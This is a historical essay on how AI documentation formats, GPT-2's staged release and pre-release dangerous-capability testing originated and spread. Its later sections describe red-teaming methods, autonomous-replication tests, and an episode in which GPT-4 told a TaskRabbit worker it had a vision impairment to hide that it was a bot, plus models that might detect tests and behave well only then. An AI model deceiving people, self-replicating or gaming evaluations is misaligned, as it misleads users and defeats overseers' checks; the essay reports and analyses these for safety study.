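| May 2018 | Holland and colleagues date their draft, and Bender and Friedman submit their paper to a journal |
| August 2018 | Hind and colleagues release IBM's proposal |
| October 2018 | Mitchell and colleagues release model cards |
| December 2018 | The journal publishes *Data Statements* |

Bender and Friedman were giving talks about data statements four months before the datasheets draft appeared. *Eval Factsheets*, a 2025 paper from Meta by Bordes, Ross and colleagues, gets this history wrong. It credits datasheets with introducing structured questionnaires and says that Bender and Friedman developed data statements "building on this foundation". The paper's own citations conflict with that order, since they date datasheets to 2021 and data statements to 2018.

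The influence could also have run the other way, from Bender and Friedman to datasheets. Their talk at Microsoft in March 2018 probably came too late, because Gebru and colleagues' draft of that month already had a full set of questions, two worked examples and a history of safety standards in three industries. The talks in November are a more plausible source. The two groups also had a personal connection, because Bender had edited the proceedings of a 2017 workshop on ethics in language processing with Hanna Wallach, a datasheets author, and Margaret Mitchell, later first author on the model cards paper. These contacts gave the groups an opportunity to share the idea, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

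The contents of the two formats are weak evidence of independence. Datasheets have a section on the motivation for creating a dataset, and data statements have one on the "curation rationale", but almost anyone designing such a form would include that. The two groups also modelled their formats on different older practices, but this counts for less because IBM's researchers also chose a new model while openly building on other people's formats. Bender and Friedman called the other proposals "independent", but they had some credit to gain by saying so. The talks in 2017 are better evidence. They make it very unlikely that data statements came from datasheets. Datasheets were probably independent too, although the group behind them may have heard about the other project.

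The nutrition label project can hardly have begun as a response to the datasheets draft, because it already had a website by 2 April, ten days after that draft went online. The MIT group had probably found the other proposals while working on its own. Citations alone would make the label look like a follower, because Holland and colleagues discussed datasheets and a "forthcoming study" on data statements in their May draft, where they called their own approach different but complementary. The label's name is weak evidence of contact with anyone, because researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft had earlier designed a "privacy nutrition label", and another team published a "nutritional label" for ranking algorithms in 2018.

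IBM's case is simpler because Hind and colleagues credited all three dataset formats, writing that their proposal "is inspired by and builds upon" them. They also referred readers to the datasheets paper for the history of safety standards. This is diffusion, though with a large change, since the supplier's declaration and the focus on whole services came from elsewhere.

Model cards have the closest connection to an earlier format, datasheets. Gebru was an author of both the datasheets and model cards papers, and she moved from Microsoft to Google between them. The datasheets draft had also proposed a datasheet for trained models, with information about "the model's training data and tested behavior", which is a short description of a model card. Both papers point out that carmakers for years tested crashes with dummies modelled on men, and that women suffered because drug trials had left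 them out. Both then cite a 1998 American rule that required drug trials to report results by sex, race and age. Any one of these shared examples could be a coincidence, but together they would be strong evidence of a connection even if the papers had no author in common. In a later version of the datasheets paper, Gebru and colleagues called model cards "follow-up work".

Mitchell and colleagues knew of IBM's proposal by October and cited an August press report about it. But they listed FactSheets among the documents that describe a model's datasets, although IBM had designed them for complete services. They would probably not have made this mistake if they had based model cards on IBM's format. Both formats seem instead to derive partly from datasheets.

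So about three of the five formats originated independently: data statements, datasheets and the nutrition label. The true number may be lower, since researchers who meet at the same workshops can pick up ideas from each other without any record of it.

### Evidence of bias and European data law

In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru published a study of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was almost always right about light-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time. This kind of bias is an obvious candidate for a common pressure. Gebru and colleagues gave it as a reason for datasheets, Holland and colleagues mentioned skin-shade bias in facial recognition, and Mitchell and colleagues described how commercial systems had failed to detect Buolamwini's face.

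But the study cannot have prompted data statements, which Bender and Friedman had presented in public the previous year. Their examples come from language, including a program that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants too low because it had learned to associate the word "Mexican" with negative words. Hind and colleagues began by asking what would make customers trust an AI service. Gebru had helped to produce the study's evidence of the problem and then worked on two of the remedies, so to that extent she was a common source as well as someone responding to a common pressure.

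All five groups could have felt a broader and older pressure. By 2016 researchers had shown that software trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and both Gebru and Bender cited that work. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes a "wave of convergent" proposals from 2017 to 2019 in response to many kinds of potential harm. Documentation was also a natural solution because other industries had plenty of standard paperwork to imitate.

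The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is a weaker explanation for the formats. Gebru and colleagues named it, and some of their questions help to reveal whether a dataset complies with it. Lawyers persuaded them to ask for facts rather than whether the creators had obeyed the law. This advice affected the wording of one format, but it does not explain why five appeared. Most of the groups were American, and when Bender and Friedman made a legal argument, it concerned Americans' right to challenge government decisions.

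### From model cards to system cards

Organisations soon began to borrow from one another's formats. Microsoft, Google and IBM all tried datasheets internally, and Google released a shorter version, the data card, with a large image dataset. In 2019 the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and campaigners, held a workshop on guidance that would draw on datasheets, model cards and FactSheets. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML v0 Draft Chapter 2* (2021) adds a practical reason for requiring documentation, which is that staff can use the requirement to argue for more time and money to do the work.

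Data statements probably began independently of datasheets but later incorporated material from them. In 2020, 38 language researchers from 16 countries tried the format in a three-day online workshop, most of them on their own datasets. McMillan-Major and colleagues used their comments to revise the format, then compared it with datasheets and filled the remaining gaps. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a set of criteria for judging how open an AI model is, combines two other lines of work. Its criteria include a model card and a data card, and the data card should follow guidelines from the Data Nutrition Project, which grew out of the MIT label.

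Model cards spread furthest. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. By then Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offered a tool for writing the cards, and students could take lessons on them.

In December 2025 Bordes and colleagues extended the approach to tests of AI models, with 27 questions about who made a test, what it measures and how far to trust it. They write that they adapted the datasheets template, although the name Eval Factsheets suggests that they started from IBM's format, so even an unusual name can mislead about a format's source.

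The origin of system cards, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers now publish with major models, is similarly hard to trace. Bordes and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Gursoy and Kakadiaris for the format, which they describe as covering a complete AI system, including its training data, design and the setting in which people use it. The name resembles "model card", but Mitchell and colleagues wanted a page or two about a single model, while some system cards run to more than a hundred pages. Their scope is closer to what IBM's researchers proposed in August 2018, when they argued that customers need to know about the whole service. System cards may still have originated independently of IBM's proposal, since anyone who sells a complete system has an obvious reason to document all of it.

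## Staged release of language models, 2019

Model cards and datasheets inform people who already have a model or dataset, but a developer can also control who gets a model and when. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It first released only a small version, then three larger ones over the next nine months. This became the best-known case of staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps, by size or by group of users, so that people can study the risks between steps. Other organisations held back large language models in the same year, but most were following OpenAI's example.

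### Nine months and four models

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models with more parameters generally write more coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code.

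| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI and its partners did beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Staff tried out the full model internally |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI watched online forums for misuse and discussed publication with other researchers |
| August | 774 million | Outside researchers began to study the larger models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Partners ran a second survey and tested extremist text, and OpenAI built a better detector |

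OpenAI staff began to worry about the model while playing with it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on interviews with OpenAI employees, who are given pseudonyms. One remembered colleagues saying that the model shouldn't be released before the American midterm elections of November 2018. A month or two after the elections, the same employee was sitting in an airport, using the model to generate fake news about Brexit, and was alarmed at how good the model had become.

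By May, OpenAI believed that many others could already train something like the 355-million-parameter model and that releasing it would therefore add little risk. It had found people discussing misuse on public forums, but they showed little technical skill and the discussion soon declined. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) attributed much of this discussion to the publicity around GPT-2's announcement.

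OpenAI also gave four institutions access to the larger models under a legal agreement. At one of them, Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one cohort found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. But a person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist might, so the result reflected both the model and human selection. In a second study, software filtered the samples. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774-million model was already public, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave the small increase of 0.19 points as a reason to release the full model.

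Other results were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and it produced propaganda for all four. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. The difference matters because people write most text. Suppose 1% of a million articles are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will catch 9,500 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 49,500 human-written ones. At 99.9%, it will catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

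OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, though it admitted it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. By November, other groups had published models of about the same size, and one employee told Shevlane that this contributed to the final decision. The studies were therefore only part of the reason OpenAI released the full model when it did.

### Who credits OpenAI

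The law professor Rebecca Crootof gave the fullest version of the single-origin story in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). She called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" and listed organisations that had restricted their own models under its influence. She had ties to OpenAI, which thanked her in its February post for comments on a draft, and she thanked two of its employees in her article. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, agreed with her in *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some people praised the company for introducing norms that had not existed before.

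These accounts mostly credit OpenAI with starting a debate, which is easier to defend than a claim that it invented the method. OpenAI did prompt discussion, and in March 2019 it and the Partnership on AI held a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss when to publish risky work. Partnership on AI's *When is it appropriate to publish high-stakes AI research?* reports an informal survey of 20 researchers that found support for openness in almost all cases, for review before publication, and for sharing within trusted groups. But the researchers agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

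It is also less clear when staged release was invented than is usually assumed. In February OpenAI called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and promised only to discuss it again in six months. The term "staged release" appeared in a May update to the post, which MIT Technology Review described as a change of position. In November Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had adopted a staged process instead of releasing the full model in February. OpenAI may have intended further releases from the beginning, but its published statements do not show this. Strictly speaking, the February release was a partial release that became the first stage of a series only in May.

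### Grover, Hugging Face and HAIM

Three other groups held back large models between May and August 2019, and all three left evidence of what they took from OpenAI. Without that evidence, the close dates might suggest that the groups came up with the idea independently, especially as several groups were building similar systems and many people were worried about fake news.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington built Grover to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. The model was similar to GPT-2 and came in almost the same sizes. In a footnote to *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) thanked "OpenAI's Staged Release Policy for GPT2" for drawing attention to the danger. They started the project in April and published in late May, releasing the smaller generators publicly and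 the largest only to researchers who asked for it by email.

Their reasons differed from OpenAI's. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he considered it more dangerous to keep such models from researchers than to release them. He delayed the largest one partly to avoid upsetting other language researchers who thought it dangerous. His team released it in September, before OpenAI had finished its own series of releases, reasoning that similar models were by then available.

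Hugging Face, a company then developing chatbots, was more explicit. In May it announced that it was aligning itself with OpenAI "in not releasing a bigger model until they do" (quoted by Shevlane). A staff member explained that the company had borrowed heavily from GPT-2 and that releasing a larger model first would have been unfair.

In August the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, noting that this was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the risk. In Shipan and Volden's terms this was imitation rather than learning, because AI21 copied a policy whose main justification it doubted.

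In August, OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face and Grover's makers had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches to us". OpenAI had an interest in claiming followers, but the followers' own statements support the claim, and they had little to gain by crediting OpenAI. All three are cases of diffusion, though Hugging Face and AI21 adopted only part of the practice. They capped the size of the models they released and left OpenAI to study the risks and decide when to release larger ones.

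GPT-2 itself was much closer to a multiple discovery. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. In January, before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Google researchers described a related system, Transformer-XL, in a post that listed generating "realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this post influenced the release plan, because staff expected Google to publish in the ordinary way and wanted to frame the issue first. Several other laboratories were therefore close to the same capability, but there is no record that any of them was planning a staged release.

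### Google's chatbots

In January 2020 Google researchers announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on social media conversations. They did not release it, citing unresolved problems with safety and bias, but said they might do so in the coming months. In 2021 Google announced a successor, LaMDA, which it also kept private until 2022, when it let small groups of the public try it.

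Google's stated reason is plausible, but a chatbot that insults people harms its maker's reputation as well as its users. Microsoft learned this in 2016, when internet users goaded its Twitter bot, Tay, into posting offensive messages and the company had to withdraw it and apologise. In December 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because it had more to lose from wrong answers.

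Google's cloud-computing division had fewer reservations and gave free computing power to students trying to replicate GPT-2. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan of Brown University, thought the division wanted to show off its chips in competition with Nvidia's. He said it also asked the Brown students to release their model quietly because it feared headlines about Google giving out dangerous computing power. His account suggests that commercial interest could override concern about misuse, and that fear of bad publicity affected even those helping with the replications.

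A commercial motive for withholding Meena is possible, because a private model cannot help competitors. But companies can also have commercial reasons to release a model. In an October 2022 email reproduced by Willison (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed releasing a model to discourage others from doing so and to make it harder for new projects to get funding. We can therefore infer little about the motive from the decision to withhold Meena, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers responsible for it. Safety and reputation are both credible explanations, but there is no direct evidence of a commercial motive.

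OpenAI's influence on Google is also uncertain. Meena came eleven months after GPT-2, and an OpenAI employee believed that the controversy had made it harder for any company to present a new model as harmless. Such common pressure is plausible, but the employee was in effect claiming credit for OpenAI. In any case, Google did not stage Meena's release, since no later stage followed.

### Where the idea came from

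People had proposed restricting or delaying research long before GPT-2. Five precedents are often mentioned, and their connections to OpenAI's decision vary greatly.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report, has the best-documented link to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Its authors, mainly from Oxford and Cambridge with some from OpenAI, asked whether researchers should withhold or delay some AI findings for security reasons, and recommended studying different degrees of openness. The lead author, Miles Brundage, later joined OpenAI. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that Brundage was heavily involved in the decision. A co-author at OpenAI told Shevlane that talking about publication norms was easier than acting on them.

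The link to OpenAI's charter of April 2018 is equally clear, because the February post quotes it. In the charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing", but it did not say how or commit to anything as specific as releasing models in stages.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default. Neither OpenAI's post nor Shevlane's account of the decision mentions this policy, though the timing suggests it may have influenced the decision. The institute's documented involvement came in June 2019, when one of its researchers helped persuade a student not to publish a copy of GPT-2.

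The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research has a weaker link to OpenAI's staged release. In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on making the virus spread between ferrets. The board later accepted revised versions, which the journals published in 2012. OpenAI's post mentions debates about responsible publication in biotechnology, which would include the H5N1 dispute, but does not name it.

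Software companies had also released products gradually for years. Gmail began by invitation in 2004, and from 2013 Google's app store let developers send an update to a small percentage of users first, which Google called a "staged rollout". The term "staged release" could come from this practice, but OpenAI did not cite it. OpenAI drew openly on "responsible disclosure" in computer security, which means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing the details once there has been time to fix it. The analogy is imperfect because no software maker could issue a fix for convincing fake news.

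OpenAI gave everyone a weak version and then stronger ones, using what it learned from each to decide about the next. None of the five precedents worked this way. A gradual rollout normally gives the same product to more and more people.

### The case against withholding GPT-2

Many researchers thought the release was a publicity stunt, or that GPT-2 was too small an advance to need special treatment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for telling journalists first and argued that its unilateral decision endangered the field's norms of open publication, according to ACM SIGAI. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* pointed out that outsiders could not fully check the results.

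Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an organisation that teaches machine learning, made the case for release the day after the announcement. He estimated that training a copy in a month would take 80 graphics processors, which would cost about $50,000 to rent, and perhaps twice that after trial and error. He argued that a foreign government could easily pay this to influence an election, but many of the people trying to detect its propaganda could not. Withholding the model would therefore handicap the defenders more than the most dangerous attackers. But Howard also saw value in giving others a few months to prepare, and he ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

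Zellers and colleagues found that Grover recognised its own fake articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors, and concluded that researchers need access to strong generators to develop defences. Solaiman and colleagues answered that release also enables misuse. They found that a detector built from a different kind of model, RoBERTa, did better than one of equal capacity built from GPT-2, which partly contradicted Grover's results. The RoBERTa detector still needed examples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI had published a large collection in May. A developer can therefore help people build detectors without releasing the generator, although it decides which examples they get.

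The replications tested how long withholding the model could delay wider access to it. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish his version unless someone changed his mind. The work took him about 200 hours and used computing power from Google that he valued at about $43,000. OpenAI staff explained their concerns to him in a call, but he still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, and that the important thing was for the field to get used to caution before it built something more dangerous. Leahy decided against publishing. His version also turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.

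On 20 August OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible", since nobody had yet released a model of the full size. Two days later Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released one. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing power, most of it on failed variations, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for less than $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model whose output was easier to control. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy delayed the public availability of such models by four to seven months.

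OpenAI had said from the start that others could copy GPT-2, but that it hoped to limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion. Its staff also told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. They expected progress to speed up and wanted the field to practise before the stakes were higher. By this standard a delay of a few months was a modest success, and some sceptics accepted the argument. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not very useful for something so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

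Shevlane argues that OpenAI weakened its own policy by giving so few researchers access to GPT-2, because the restrictions encouraged replications. Zellers's group had applied to study the model and built Grover after learning how restricted their access would be. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2.

### The idea, the name and the first prominent use

Biologists and security researchers had argued for years about whether to withhold dangerous research or delay its release, and the 2018 report had already applied the question to AI. OpenAI staff helped write that report, so the company was one of several contributors to the general idea rather than its originator.

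OpenAI has a better claim to originating the specific method of publishing a language model in increasing sizes and studying each before releasing the next. No earlier example is documented, and the groups that did something similar in 2019 already knew of OpenAI's decision. Though app developers already had "staged rollouts", OpenAI also seems to have been the first to apply the name "staged release" to AI models, in May 2019, and was clearly the first to do so prominently.

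The term "staged release" soon came to cover more than OpenAI's original method. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report, later moved to Hugging Face and treated staged release as a general option for developers in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). One of her examples is the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI first offered it through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the model itself later, but someone leaked the model after 12 days. The stages in that case were levels of access, as they were in the restricted releases of 2026. This kind of release requires someone to decide who gets access first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make that decision, so that testers would not fear losing early access if they published unflattering results.

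## Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, 2022–2026

Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in 2019, its partners tested how credible people found the model's fake news and whether it could write extremist propaganda. By 2023 developers were testing whether their newest models could break into computer systems, help someone make a weapon or copy themselves to new servers. Tests of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm are called dangerous capability evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments all adopted them within about two years. These organizations shared so many staff, advisers and funders that the similar timing is poor evidence that they developed the idea independently. China's pre-release tests began separately, but they mostly cover things other than dangerous capabilities.

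### How the tests work

An evaluator starts with a threat, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and chooses tasks to represent it. The evaluator then tries to get the model to perform as well as it can on those tasks, which researchers call elicitation, and compares its performance with the level that would cause concern.

Beth Barnes led ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley. The team became a separate organisation in late 2023 and is now called METR. In a 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes explained that her team imagined the easiest way for a model to seize power, picked out the hardest steps and turned them into tasks. For example, the testers might give a model a credit card and tell it to set up a server running a copy of itself. If it failed, they considered whether slightly different tools would have helped, supplied them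 and tried again. Sometimes they had the model suggest several actions and chose the best one themselves. They also corrected some of its false statements by hand, because they thought further training could remove such mistakes.

This much help is reasonable because small improvements can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole task about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If a better tool raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. An evaluator who tests the model without added tools could therefore judge it harmless a few months before someone uses such tools to make it dangerous.

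Ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model answers a fixed set of questions, and developers advertise high scores. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a high score is bad news for the developer, so the developer has a reason not to try very hard to get one.

Red-teaming is more closely related to dangerous capability evaluation. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which one side tried to think like the Soviet Union. Red-teamers of language models try to provoke harmful behaviour. Some definitions of red-teaming also cover dangerous capability evaluations. *STAR* (2024), for instance, adopts a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that includes the search for harmful capabilities as well as harmful outputs. But tricking a chatbot into insulting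 people reveals a gap in its training, while a capability evaluation tests what the model could do if nothing restrained it.

### Red teams and hazard analyses, 2021–2022

OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) included a hazard analysis of its code-writing model, Codex, partly to encourage other large projects to do the same. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Codex did not yet make malware much easier to write. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) set out a procedure in which an evaluation of the model's capabilities informs the analysis of what could go wrong. An expert had to interpret and classify the model's outputs, which took a lot of work.

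*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes an automated search for bad behaviour. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a third program flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Training the questioner to provoke more of them raised the rate above 40%, but its questions became less varied because it repeatedly exploited one weakness. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

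OpenAI had outside experts probe its image generator, DALL-E 2, which it announced in April 2022. Anthropic instead recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who tried 38,961 times to make a chatbot misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) analysed these attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, comparing four types of model at three sizes. Models that had learned from human feedback were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other types showed no such trend. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results depend heavily on the ideas of a few people. Anthropic released the attacks with a datasheet, a format that Gebru and colleagues had proposed four years earlier.

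These projects were less independent than they look. Ethan Perez, the lead author of DeepMind's paper, also co-wrote Anthropic's paper seven months later. Both teams drew on Facebook researchers' 2021 collection of hostile conversations with chatbots. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic also discussed DeepMind's method and OpenAI's work on DALL-E 2. After reading the literature, they were still unsure how to proceed, and interviewed professional content moderators. Anthropic therefore worked out many of the details itself, but it did not invent red-teaming independently.

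### GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for autonomous replication before their wider release in March 2023. A model capable of this could keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Barnes treated this ability as the point at which a model might become too dangerous, and assumed the worst case, in which no human tries to stop it.

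The testers described a task and the available tools to each model. The model chose an action, a program or a person carried it out and reported the result, and the model then chose its next action. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the internet, so a human clicked on the links it chose. Barnes thought this would make little difference to the conclusions because she expected models to have browsers soon, which they did by June 2023.

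In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers had supplied the set-up and helped the model, although news reports often present the episode as something it did entirely by itself.

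Neither model came close to replicating. GPT-4 could write a detailed plan for a phishing campaign to trick people into giving up their passwords, but would send the email before building the fake website. It did, however, quickly understand a complicated arrangement of servers and tools that Barnes later found hard to explain to people. ARC Evals reported that even the best public models seemed to fail at fairly basic steps. It also warned that its tests were not yet robust, in particular because it had not given the models extra training to fix their weaknesses. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 added that ARC had not tested the final version. The tests were therefore more reassuring about the models as ARC tested them than about what a determined user could do with them a year later.

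The tests carried risks too, so ARC Evals normally simulated any action that could do harm. If a model tried to email someone, for example, a researcher received the message and wrote the reply. ARC Evals also appointed a Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee, which could criticise it in public but could not overrule it.

### A paper with authors from three rivals

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) explained how such tests could guide decisions about training and releasing models. The lead author, Toby Shevlane, had moved to Google DeepMind after writing his thesis on GPT-2's release. The authors used "extreme" to mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation", their term for what ARC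 Evals had tested. They recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

They also proposed alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. These are harder, because a model that says it doesn't mind being shut down might behave differently if it had a real chance to prevent it.

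The paper acknowledges that testing can miss dangers. Developers cannot test for threats they have not imagined. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that it reasoned much better when told to work step by step. A model that detects it is being tested could behave well only during the test. If developers train models to pass the tests, a pass no longer means much, as with Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

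Shevlane and colleagues described some work that did not come from ARC. OpenAI and its outside experts had tested GPT-4's hacking skills and whether it could buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was studying manipulation with a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. These tests suggest that the companies would have examined some dangerous capabilities even without ARC. But by then the companies were also planning this work together. Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at ARC. The rest came mainly from universities and policy institutes.

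The paper's acknowledgements thank Barnes and the participants in two events in February 2023, a discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. Jade Leung of OpenAI, one of the paper's authors, helped organise the workshop. So the leading developers had a common source for this approach before GPT-4 was public. In Responsible Scaling Policies and the Seoul commitments of 2024, they later used the results of such tests to decide which protections a model needs.

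### Britain, America and the European Union

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised internal and external red-teaming before releasing major new models, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, bias, and the capacity of models to "self-replicate".

Self-replication is better evidence of contact than the other items, because fewer officials would have thought of it by themselves. ARC Evals had tested for it in GPT-4, and the May paper had listed it. In October, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government and also mentioned self-replication. Novelists and AI theorists had imagined self-copying machines long before, so the officials could have got the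 idea without ARC. But two of the companies that made the July commitments had hired ARC's testers or given them access a few months earlier, which makes a common source much more likely.

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes within a week of each other. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised the world's first on 26 October 2023. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American one on 1 November, and Britain launched its own the next day. Both governments were preparing for the same summit at Bletchley Park, so the institutes weren't necessarily independent, even though six days is too short for one government to have copied the other's announcement from scratch. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that already had ARC Evals as a partner. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

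The European Union was the first of these governments to make testing a lasting legal duty. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use, such as in hiring or policing, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. A voluntary code from 2025 lists what to test for: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. The list is close to the one in the May 2023 paper. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote that paper, helped lead the drafting of the code.

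### China's security assessments

China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, about a week before the White House announced its commitments. The timing of both was probably a response to ChatGPT, but China's method came from its own earlier regulations. Since 2018, Chinese regulators had required a security assessment from online services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 rules applied this requirement to chatbots and other generative services for the public.

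A technical standard of February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. When the model is tested on a sample of these questions, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Another set of questions checks that the model does not refuse too often.

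The Chinese assessment tests for something different from ARC's. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it can pass the Chinese assessment, while ARC's testers would try to get past the refusal to find out what the model knows. A model that criticises the Communist Party but cannot do anything dangerous would fail the Chinese assessment and pass ARC's. China and the West therefore made a multiple discovery only if the safeguard is defined broadly as testing before release, because China's 2023 assessments don't qualify as tests for capabilities that could cause severe harm.

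The two approaches later became more similar. The 2024 standard called for providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people or replicate themselves, but set no tests for these. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and self-replication. Western developers had by then been publishing such tests for two years, so this kind of testing probably spread to China from the West.

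### The people and money behind the tests

Many of those who developed the Western tests changed employers along the way, often before the new employer adopted the practice.

| Person | Connections |
|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | Co-wrote DeepMind's red-teaming paper, then Anthropic's |
| Beth Barnes | Worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, then led ARC Evals |
| Paul Christiano | Worked at OpenAI, founded ARC, co-wrote the May 2023 paper, advised Britain's taskforce and joined the American institute in 2024 |
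| Jack Clark | Worked at OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its red-teaming paper and the May 2023 paper |
| Jade Leung | Co-wrote the May 2023 paper while at OpenAI, then became chief technology officer of the British institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | Co-wrote DeepMind's red-teaming paper, then led research at the British institute |
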